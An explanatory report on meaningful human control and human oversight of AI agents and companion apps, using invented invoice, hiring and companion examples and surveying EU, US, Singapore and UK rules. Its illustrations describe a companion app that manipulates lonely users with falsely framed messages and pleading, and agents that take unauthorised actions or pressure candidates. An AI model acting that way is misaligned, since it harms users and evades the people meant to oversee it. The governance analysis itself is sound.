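# Meaningful human control and human choice in AI agents and emotionally engaging AI

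## What human control and human choice mean

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether people are still in charge of a machine that acts without waiting for orders. A system meets the standard when it responds to the relevant human reasons and when an investigator could trace its conduct to a person who understands it and can answer for it. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and engineers and philosophers have since applied it to self-driving cars, surgical robots and AI in general. User choice is a related idea that concerns whether a person can, in practice, start, refuse, redirect, pause or leave an interaction with an AI system.

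These ideas are pressing for two kinds of AI product. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. It can do a great deal of damage while its owner isn't watching. A companion is a conversational AI system that people design or use to sustain an emotional relationship with its user. Even if it only talks, it may take up much of the user's free time.

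### An invoice agent and a companion app

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to pay invoices from a few hundred suppliers. The agent reads each emailed invoice, compares it with the purchase order and delivery note, and pays it from the company's bank account. The company is both the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and its deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The overseer is an accounts clerk whose job is to watch the payments and step in when something looks wrong. The suppliers are affected persons because they bear the consequences of a late or missing payment, though the agent does not act for them.

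The second example is a companion app that remembers what its user has told it, such as her sister's name or her job interview on Thursday. It also sends messages first, so on Thursday evening it asks how the interview went. The user pays a monthly subscription. The company decides what the app stores, how warmly it writes and how often it starts a conversation. Both examples are invented, and they are simple enough to test definitions on.

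### From autonomous weapons to a general theory

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who urged the British government to regulate such weapons and wanted human control over each individual attack. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists several worries behind the phrase: robots may be unable to tell combatants from civilians, it may be wrong in principle to leave killing to a machine, and there may be nobody a court could fairly blame for a war crime. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) builds on the worry about blame and describes the concept as a way to avoid "responsibility gaps", situations in which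 no moral agent is responsible.

Diplomats have not settled the matter. In November 2026 the states party to the UN convention on conventional weapons gave themselves two years to draft an instrument but set no mandate for a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The coalition Stop Killer Robots still wants a ban on weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

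Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complained that neither policy-makers nor designers had a detailed theory of meaningful human control, so they borrowed one from the philosophy of free will. The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone acting under a potent drug fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, so the two requirements become conditions on the system, which they call tracking and tracing.

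### Tracking and tracing

A system tracks a reason if its behaviour would have been different had the reason been different. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the point with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and labelled new pictures correctly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

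The invoice agent can fail in the same way. Suppose it pays any invoice with a known supplier's letterhead and a plausible amount. For two years, every such invoice is genuine. Then a fraudster copies the letterhead and puts in a new bank account, and the agent pays because it never checked whether the company owed the money. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of control. To learn whether the agent tracks the debt, which is the company's reason for paying, someone has to submit a similar invoice for money the company doesn't owe and see whether the agent still pays.

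Tracking requires the agent both to get the facts right and to change its behaviour when people's reasons change. If the finance director disputes a delivery of warped timber and wants to withhold payment, the agent must withhold it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a threshold of reliability that varies with the purpose, rather than requiring perfection. They also point out that simplifying the surroundings can improve tracking without changing the machine, as separate lanes would for self-driving cars that handle cyclists badly. Limiting the invoice agent to a closed list of suppliers whose bank details a person has checked would have a similar effect.

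Tracing requires that at least one human involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. She need not be at the controls when the harm occurs. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of doing anything at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink before driving.

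The hardest requirement to meet is that the same person has both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something similar could easily happen when an AI agent handles invoices. The software vendor's engineers know that the agent is poor at spotting altered bank details, but they assume that the customer checks them. The customer's finance director accepts responsibility for the payments, but she believes that the agent does the checking. If a payment then goes to a fraudster, nobody involved had both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility needed to prevent it. Naming the director as the accountable person in a policy document would not close this gap, but teaching her what the agent misses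 would begin to.

### Immediate and distant reasons

So far "the company's reasons" has meant its reasons for one payment, but most of what a firm cares about is larger than that. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) adopt Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal (immediate) and distal (distant) reasons. Immediate reasons concern a single act, such as braking now, sending this draft or paying this invoice. Distant reasons are the plans, values and duties of a role that the act is supposed to serve, such as getting home safely or keeping the firm solvent and honest. A self-driving car can respond flawlessly to every reason to slow down or merge and still fail to serve the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

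Baum and colleagues illustrate the point with an imagined secretary agent that manages a research-group leader's mail. It declines each meeting for a decent reason, either because the slot was taken or because the topic was marginal. Over a week, most of the refusals go to students, because they ask at short notice. The leader takes mentoring seriously and would be dismayed by this pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

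Suppose the invoice agent spends a month paying every correct invoice on the day it arrives. The furniture maker's biggest customer pays late, and by the twenty-fifth the account cannot cover wages. A human bookkeeper would have used the thirty days that most suppliers allow. Or suppose a purchasing manager's brother sends several modest consultancy invoices, each with a signed purchase order. The agent pays them all, and by the end of the year the firm has funded a fraud. An overseer who checked each payment separately would have approved them all, because the paperwork for each was in order.

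These thought experiments show only that the failure is possible, but Baum and colleagues give a persuasive explanation for expecting it. A new bookkeeper learns the firm's distant reasons through training and conversation, and her manager can ask whether she understands why something matters. Agents have no dependable equivalent, so somebody has to state those reasons explicitly before an agent starts work.

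Accounts of meaningful human control differ on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad end. Their example is a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The attack is criminal but fully controlled. By the same logic, a finance director who has an agent pay sham invoices to her own shell company has that agent under meaningful human control. Veluwenkamp's view, as Baum and colleagues describe it, is stricter. The reasons that matter are those that actually count for or against an act, whether or not they motivate the principal. On this reading, the director's agent is not under meaningful human control.

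Under the strict reading, a system can track a reason that counts for everybody without tracking any particular person's reasons, so the link to a responsible person is lost. Baum and colleagues restore this link through roles. A finance director, for example, has a duty to keep the firm solvent because of her role, whether or not she cares about it. That seems right for companies, where roles are fairly clear, but it will help less where an agent's principal has no defined role.

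### People in, on and over the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in automation by their position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts. In Wood's definitions, a person in the loop takes a direct part in each decision, like a clerk who releases every payment herself. A person on the loop lets the system run but can override it at any time, like a clerk who watches the payment queue and stops any payment she objects to. When people are off the loop, nobody can guide or override the system once it is running. Recent work adds a person over the loop, who sets the system's goals and constraints. Baum and colleagues propose that this person also inspect the results and revise the constraints. A finance director is over the loop when she decides which suppliers an AI agent may pay, sets the maximum amount, and reads the log on Fridays.

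The weapons debate gives reasons not to rank these positions by how close the person is to the action. Asaro, one of the critics whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, holds that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replies that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep control even if no operator is present at the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can keep control at a distance in time and space. They doubt that following procedure is enough, because a commander can do so and still misjudge what the weapon can do.

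Being in the loop guarantees little control, because even a person whose whole task is to press a button when a light goes on is in the loop. Bode (2026), in *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, uses the term "nominal human control" for cases where people appear to perform an important function but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to perform it. A clerk who releases four hundred payments in a morning may have only nominal control.

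### What an overseer needs

Human oversight, which is narrower than control, is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system in use and intervening to reduce its risks. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that oversight never happens by accident, because an organisation has to give people the role, train them and make room for it. They also warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

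*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

*Causal power* is the ability to influence the system and its effects. The clerk has it if pressing "stop" halts a payment before the bank executes it, but not if the button only files a complaint.

*Epistemic access* means that the person overseeing the system knows enough about the situation, including the state of the system, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. If her screen shows the supplier's name and the amount but not a change of bank account, she lacks the information she needs to judge the payment.

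*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes *self-control* as the overseer's ability to act autonomously and keep her attention on the task. Many people can't do this at the end of a long day in front of identical screens. Sterz and colleagues note that self-control often comes before causal power and epistemic access, because an overseer who has stopped paying attention won't use the controls or the information on the screen.

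*Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role. A clerk whose bonus depends on the number of invoices cleared may be alert, well informed and able to reject an invoice, and still approve invoices without checking them.

The "if and only if" makes this a definition rather than an experimental result. It differs from the measure Gaube and colleagues use, which is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The two can give different results for a while. For example, a firm whose clerk meets none of the four conditions may suffer no fraud for a year because no one attempted it. The conditions are therefore the better guide before anything has gone wrong. Sterz and colleagues say that how fully an overseer must meet each condition depends on the context.

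Some experimental evidence links an overseer's power to her sense of responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a situation that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. The study does not show whether having a choice would have improved their oversight. But tracing depends on a person who feels answerable for the outcome, and an organisation that takes away her options may also take away that feeling.

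### User choice

Someone chatting with an AI companion isn't overseeing it, so it would be odd to make that person the safeguard against the product's risks. The user needs choice, meaning the practical ability to start, refuse, redirect, pause or leave the interaction. That ability depends on adequate information, real options, freedom from manipulation, and a way to leave without excessive difficulty or loss.

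Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote about weapons and cars rather than AI companions, but they started from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of ordinary people's control over their own actions, which also applies well to companions. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people in the grip of addiction or phobia lack this control. In their example, an agoraphobic sees someone in the street who needs help and agrees that he ought to go out, but cannot. People also lack control when their conduct results from a process they have reason to disown. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples of such processes are psychological manipulation, subliminal persuasion, strong nudging and strong entrapment.

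Information comes first because the other conditions for human choice mean little without it. The user should know that the companion is software, what it stores, and why it sends messages when it does. A message that reads "I was just thinking of you" gives a false reason for its arrival, when the real reason may be a scheduling rule.

A real choice includes options between the extremes. A user who must either receive every message from a companion app or delete the app, along with two years of conversation, has only a nominal choice. Real options would include silencing the messages while keeping the memory, pausing for a week, or telling the companion to drop a subject permanently.

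Manipulation is harder to define. A reminder that the user asked for serves her own plans, but a message that the company times for her loneliest hour to bring her back works through a weakness she has good reason to disown. Much ordinary friendliness falls between these cases. Friends also write when they guess that someone is feeling low, and the theory gives no way to measure when a nudge becomes a strong one.

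A user who leaves a companion may lose money or a shared history, or may grieve. Ending any attachment involves some loss, so an exit without loss is the wrong standard. The burden is intolerable when a user has concluded, for reasons she accepts, that she would be better off without the companion, but finds, like the agoraphobic, that this conclusion does not change what she does. Emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a companion that a user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other support or judgment, can make leaving this hard even if the company has put no obstacle in the way. How often this happens is an empirical question.

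An AI system can be under its maker's control and still limit its user's choice. For example, the companion's maker might set a target for daily use, and the app might then write more often and plead a little when the user says goodnight. If the behaviour changes whenever the target does, the system tracks the company's reasons. If the head of product understands what the app does to people and knows that they may blame her for it, tracing holds as well. The companion is then very well controlled by its maker's standards, even though its user cannot easily leave.

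On Veluwenkamp's strict reading, the user's interests are themselves among the relevant reasons, so the companion fails tracking. But that reading would give the company a strange defence, that it lacked control over a product doing exactly what the company built it to do. If we use separate words for control and choice, we can say that the company was in control and must therefore answer for the user's predicament. There can also be choice with hardly any control, since a user may be free to leave a chatbot at any moment even though its makers can neither predict nor explain its replies.

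### Is "meaningful" too vague?

The word "meaningful" has drawn heavy criticism. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) objects only to that word in "meaningful human control", calling it "overly vague" and "far too contentious" and adding that it draws attention to the wrong aspects of the human role. The United States has gone further and objected to "control" itself, arguing that a focus on it "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges", according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). UN experts now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks the wording probably changed because some states found the older phrase too political, and he sees the same idea in both phrases.

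Wood defends the concept of meaningful human control, but he also supplies good evidence for its critics. He observes that the works arguing hardest for it often fail to specify what it would look like in practice, and that the available interpretations lead to opposite conclusions. Human Rights Watch wants humans to control each individual attack and concludes that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons will do. Wood replies that this standard, taken literally, would also forbid anti-missile systems already in service. He holds that a person can meaningfully control a weapon that is off the loop if she has restricted in advance where, when and against what it operates. Suppose the invoice agent runs overnight, unsupervised but within strict limits. It would fail the Human Rights Watch standard because no one controls each payment, but it would probably pass Wood's, so the phrase "meaningful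 human control" gives a finance director little help in judging it.

Wood also thinks that the tracking condition is too demanding. His office thermostat keeps the room at 72 degrees Fahrenheit and has no information about a visiting colleague whom the cold could make ill. He says the thermostat is still under his control, and if the colleague suffers, he is at fault for forgetting. The argument is convincing for thermostats because their owners can foresee everything they will do. Wood relies on that foresight when he excludes systems that keep learning while in use. An agent that reads free text and picks its own next step is less foreseeable, so his argument applies only to the extent that limits on the agent make its behavior foreseeable.

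The constructive reply to the charge of vagueness is to develop the concept further rather than drop it. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) draws nine operational principles from research on defence, driving and healthcare. Under some of the more practical ones, designers should look at the whole system, including regulators and training, and distinguish the people close to its operation from those further away. They should also state how human and machine divide the work, provide a backup for when either fails, and use what they learn from the system in use to revise the design. The paper then gives a procedure: identify the subsystems, find out who can influence each of them, and draw the chain of control from those people to the machine. Calvert and colleagues had already produced a score for how well each person in the chain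 can exert control in automated driving.

A company could follow that procedure for its invoice agent in an afternoon or two, and would probably discover that the vendor's engineers and the finance director had never spoken. This answers the charge of vagueness for tracing, but less fully for tracking. Two of the nine principles restate tracking and tracing, and Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture and leaves each project to define the human reasons and validate the system against them. "Keep the firm solvent" is no clearer than "meaningful" until someone at the furniture maker specifies that the account must never fall below next month's wages. A tester can then lower the balance and watch what the agent does.

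## What laws and regulators require of human oversight

The binding rules on human oversight mostly concern decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or keeps a job. A company's duties therefore depend more on what its agent decides than on how independently the agent works. In the European Union, the two main laws are the AI Act, whose oversight duties apply from December 2027, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Most texts that specifically address AI agents come from financial regulators and Singapore. They are guidance, so no authority can fine a company merely for departing from them.

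### Which systems fall under the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk, including screening job applications, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and judging whether a person is creditworthy. AI also counts as high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a medical device.

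The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for products. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until 2 December 2027, a company that uses AI to shortlist job applicants has no duty under Article 14 or Article 26, though it already has duties under the GDPR.

Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and Article 26 binds the deployer. According to Baum and colleagues, the provider is responsible for design and development, and the deployer is responsible for organising the oversight.

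Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, which it can do without writing any code. With a general-purpose agent, this can easily happen by accident. If the furniture maker tells its office agent to rank job applicants, that one instruction could make the company responsible for the design duties in Article 14, even though it can't redesign the software. A company also becomes a provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Lawyers don't yet know what counts as one, and Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agent's standing rules would.

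### What Article 14 requires of the provider

Suppose the furniture maker buys a hiring agent that reads applications for workshop jobs, writes to candidates and draws up a shortlist, and the personnel manager oversees it. Under paragraph 1 of Article 14, the vendor must design the agent, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not to the company's own finances. The risks covered include those from misuse that the vendor could reasonably foresee.

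Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The vendor can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or both. Paragraph 4 lists five things the vendor must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Under point (a), the manager must be able to understand what the agent can and can't do, and to monitor it well enough to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". For example, she might need to know that it handles foreign qualifications badly, and to notice that it rejected every applicant over fifty last week.

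Under point (b), she must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. This duty is weak, because a warning on the screen might satisfy it even if it doesn't make her read the applications more carefully.

Point (c) requires that she be able to interpret the output correctly. If the agent gives a candidate a score of 80, she has to know whether that means an 80 per cent chance of doing the job well or a place in the top fifth of this week's applicants.

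Under point (d), the manager must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the agent, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), the manager must be able to intervene or to halt the agent with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to rest in a safe state.

Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 that sets the number of people required. It covers systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

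These abilities cover most of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. Points (a) and (c) provide epistemic access, points (d) and (e) provide causal power, and point (b) touches on self-control. But none of them concerns the fourth condition, the overseer's intentions. The personnel manager could have all five abilities and still approve the shortlist without scrutiny because her boss wants the job filled by Friday.

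### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

Under Article 26(1), the furniture maker must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the hiring agent according to the vendor's instructions. Under Article 26(2), it must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A manager who is trained and able to stop the agent, but has no time to read applications, probably lacks that support.

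The other duties are more concrete:

- Where the company controls the data that goes into the system, it must make sure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose.
- It must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.
- It must keep the logs that the system generates, as far as it controls them, for at least six months.
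- An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them.
- Where a system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people.

Article 86 also lets the rejected candidate ask for a clear explanation of the agent's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the company relied on the agent's output, the decision significantly affects her, and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The fine for breaching Article 14 or 26 can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

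### Why Article 14 fits agents awkwardly

The power to override an output is useful only if someone can review the output before it takes effect. The manager can reject the hiring agent's shortlist, but the agent has already taken several hundred small steps to produce it, such as choosing when to write to each candidate and whom to chase for a reply. It may have written to people late at night and given them until the next morning to answer, so that most of the parents dropped out. The manager can't see this from the shortlist, and by then there is no single decision she can reverse.

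Baum and colleagues argue that this problem is built into the structure of agents and that better screens won't remove it. If the manager approves each step, she loses the benefit of having an agent, but if she reviews month-end totals, the harm has already happened. They call both approaches reactive because the overseer waits for the agent to do something before responding.

Stopping an agent safely is also difficult. A lift that halts between floors with its brakes on is in a safe state, but the invoice agent is not if a clerk stops it after it has paid a supplier and before it has recorded the payment. On its next run, the agent finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. Somebody has to define the safe state in advance for an agent that works across several systems.

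Baum and colleagues' remedy is to put the principal over the loop. She sets the agent's rules in advance, revises them afterwards, and sets the escalation conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. They argue that this can satisfy Article 14. The principal can inspect the agent's course of action, which serves point (a). Stating her reasons in a usable form helps with point (c), and revisable rules together with automatic tripwires serve points (d) and (e).

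The argument is plausible, especially since paragraph 3 already ties oversight to the level of autonomy. The link to point (c) is the weakest, because giving an agent good instructions is a different skill from interpreting its output. Since this reading comes from scholars rather than a court, a deployer who relied on it alone would be taking a risk. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet their conditions in any demanding sense. They conclude that if the conditions are necessary for effective oversight, organisations should hold back high-risk uses until agents can meet them. They also concede that a written set of rules and a regular inspection could end up providing only the appearance of oversight, a form of the wider criticism that oversight rules lend legitimacy to bad systems.

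Baum and colleagues' account of who must answer for a failure helps divide work between a vendor and its customer. A principal who writes careless rules or never reads the logs is at fault. If her rules were reasonable and the system failed to follow them, the provider must answer for the failure. Both may owe a full explanation for the same harm. But the account concerns moral responsibility and leaves open who must pay compensation, so the furniture maker would do well to settle that in its contract.

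### When a person has a right to a human decision

Unlike the AI Act, which regulates AI systems, the GDPR gives rights to the person a decision is about. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The maximum fine for a breach is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

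Whether Article 22 applies then depends on the word "solely". In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities warned organisations against fabricating human involvement to avoid the article. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are not binding, but courts have taken a similar view. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown their role to be more than symbolic.

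A case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency, raised a harder problem because the human and the machine were in different companies. SCHUFA calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay, and a bank refused the person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. If that were right, the person would have had little protection, because SCHUFA could have attributed the decision to the bank, and the bank could have attributed it to its loan officer.

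The Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every consumer loan application. The Court of Justice set no threshold for "strongly", so it is unclear whether the ruling would apply if loan officers departed from the score in a fifth of cases. A deployer can prepare for this uncertainty by recording how often its overseers disagree with the system and why. A low rate of disagreement proves little by itself, since the system may be good, but the deployer would find it hard to defend records that give no reasons.

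A person may also ask how the decision was made. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Article 22 may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording that would make automated decisions easier to justify under a contract.

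Consumers who buy financial services online have a more direct right to reach a person. Under EU Directive 2023/2673, a trader who uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice must provide human intervention if a consumer asks for it before entering the contract or, in justified cases, afterwards. The person must speak the language in which the trader gave the pre-contract information. EU countries had to apply these rules from 19 June 2026, and each sets its own penalties. The right applies even when there has been no fully automated decision, so a customer can use it just because a chatbot's explanation of a loan is confusing.

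In September 2026 California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. The word "alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely" in the GDPR, since a supervisor who clicks "confirm" has technically taken part. California's separate privacy regulations on automated decisions contain a usable test, which counts a person as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations cover decisions about loans, housing, education, health care and employment, including dismissal, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027.

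### What financial regulators ask of banks

Financial regulators have written more about agents than most other regulators, because banks are starting to let agents move money. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, released *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for consultation on 10 June and published the final version on 15 October. The FSB's decisions are not legally binding, so the document's effect depends mainly on whether national supervisors adopt its ideas.

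The draft already took account of how little people can review at scale, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. In the final version, the FSB strengthened its advice on agents. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, CNA reported, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. The intensity should also reflect how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). Such a trigger is an escalation condition, so the regulators' approach here is much the same as that of Baum and colleagues.

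The FSB also dropped its recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". It instead advises firms to recognise that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The comparison was somewhat useful because an employee has a manager and a spending limit, but it suggested that firms could instruct an agent as they would a new employee.

An agent can also change faster than an employee. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change "if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". A firm should therefore review its approval triggers whenever the vendor connects the agent to a new tool.

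In April 2026, American regulators revised their guidance on the risks of banks' models but left out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, filled this gap on 4 November 2026 by announcing a framework for its examiners in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The bulletin's title is the federal government's new term for AI.

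The OCC's framework creates no new duties. Banks don't even have to use it to assess themselves, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that its language is mostly "may" and "could", and the OCC expects to keep updating it. But examiners may refer to it when they visit banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), and they can still enforce the existing rules on lending, payments and consumer protection.

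Under the framework, risk depends mainly on what a system can do to people and money, and much less on how advanced it is. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) repeats the OCC's example that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners can weigh seven factors, which Steptoe lists as the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance (where the system comes from). They can then place the use in one of four tiers, ranging from Tier 4, for tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, to Tier 1, for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. The OCC supplies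 no scoring formula and no fixed list of controls for each tier, so two examiners could disagree about the same agent.

For uses with serious consequences, examiners look at whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Steptoe concludes that naming a reviewer may not be enough. The bank may also need to be able to suspend an autonomous agent quickly, reduce its permissions and contain the damage. The framework lists as a risk an agent that keeps running normally while taking unauthorised actions, which ordinary technology controls may miss. For example, a dashboard that shows only whether the agent is online would not reveal those actions.

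### Singapore and Britain

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which covers agents in any industry. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deploying it, and to make particular people accountable for it. Organisations should decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones such as payments and deleting data. They should also check periodically whether the people who approve actions are still paying attention. This advice goes further than point (b) of the AI Act's Article 14, because organisations that follow it have to look at what their overseers actually do.

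Four British regulators said that organisations that deploy autonomous agents remain responsible for how they use them and for complying with existing law, Poultney (2026) reported for Law360 on 2 November. A company therefore can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 of the GDPR, with effect from February 2026. British organisations may now make automated decisions more freely, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about significant decisions and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, a test the EU has only in guidelines and case law.

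### The invoice agent under these rules

Suppose the furniture maker is in the EU. Its invoice agent isn't high-risk under the Act, because paying suppliers isn't one of the uses in Annex III and the agent isn't a safety component. Articles 14 and 26 therefore won't apply to it even after December 2027. Their oversight duties protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so the company has to protect its own money, even if the agent could empty its bank account overnight. The company also remains bound by its contracts, so a supplier who is paid late can claim interest whether a clerk or an agent caused the delay.

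The legal position changes if the finance director asks the agent to decide which private customers may pay for a table in instalments. The agent would then be judging people's creditworthiness, which is an Annex III use. The request might also make the furniture maker a provider.

The GDPR may already apply. It doesn't protect companies, which most suppliers are, but it does protect self-employed suppliers. Suppose the agent suspects a self-employed upholsterer of fraud, cancels her contract and removes her from the supplier list. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, cancelling a contract is a legal effect. The furniture maker would struggle to argue that full automation was necessary, since a clerk could easily look into a few suspected frauds a year. It should have the clerk decide, with access to the upholsterer's file and her reply to the accusation, and the power to keep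 her on the list.

The clerk's involvement may not be enough if the suspicion comes from a fraud score that the software vendor calculates for all its customers. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the vendor has arguably made its own automated decision if the company nearly always drops suppliers with bad scores.

The FSB and the OCC have no authority over a furniture maker, but it can still use their tests. Under the OCC's factors, the invoice agent appears to pose a serious risk because it acts alone, its payments are hard to recover and its software comes from outside the company. Greenberg Traurig lists payment agents among the uses that may attract closer attention from examiners. A bank running the same agent should expect questions about who can stop it and how fast, and the furniture maker's finance director could ask the same questions.

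The table lists the main instruments, with binding law first and guidance after it.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What the human must be able to do | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses); 2 August 2028 (products) | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
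| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Oversee with competence, training, authority and support | Same dates | Same ceiling |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Hear the person, reconsider the case and change the decision | 25 May 2018 | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Directive 2023/2673 | Traders selling financial services to consumers at a distance, through national law | Step in when a consumer using an online tool asks for a person | 19 June 2026 | Set by each EU country |
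| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Take a meaningful part in the decision, or review it on request | February 2026 | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| California privacy regulations on automated decisions | Businesses under the state's privacy act | Interpret the output, weigh other information and change the decision | 1 January 2027 | Fines for each violation |
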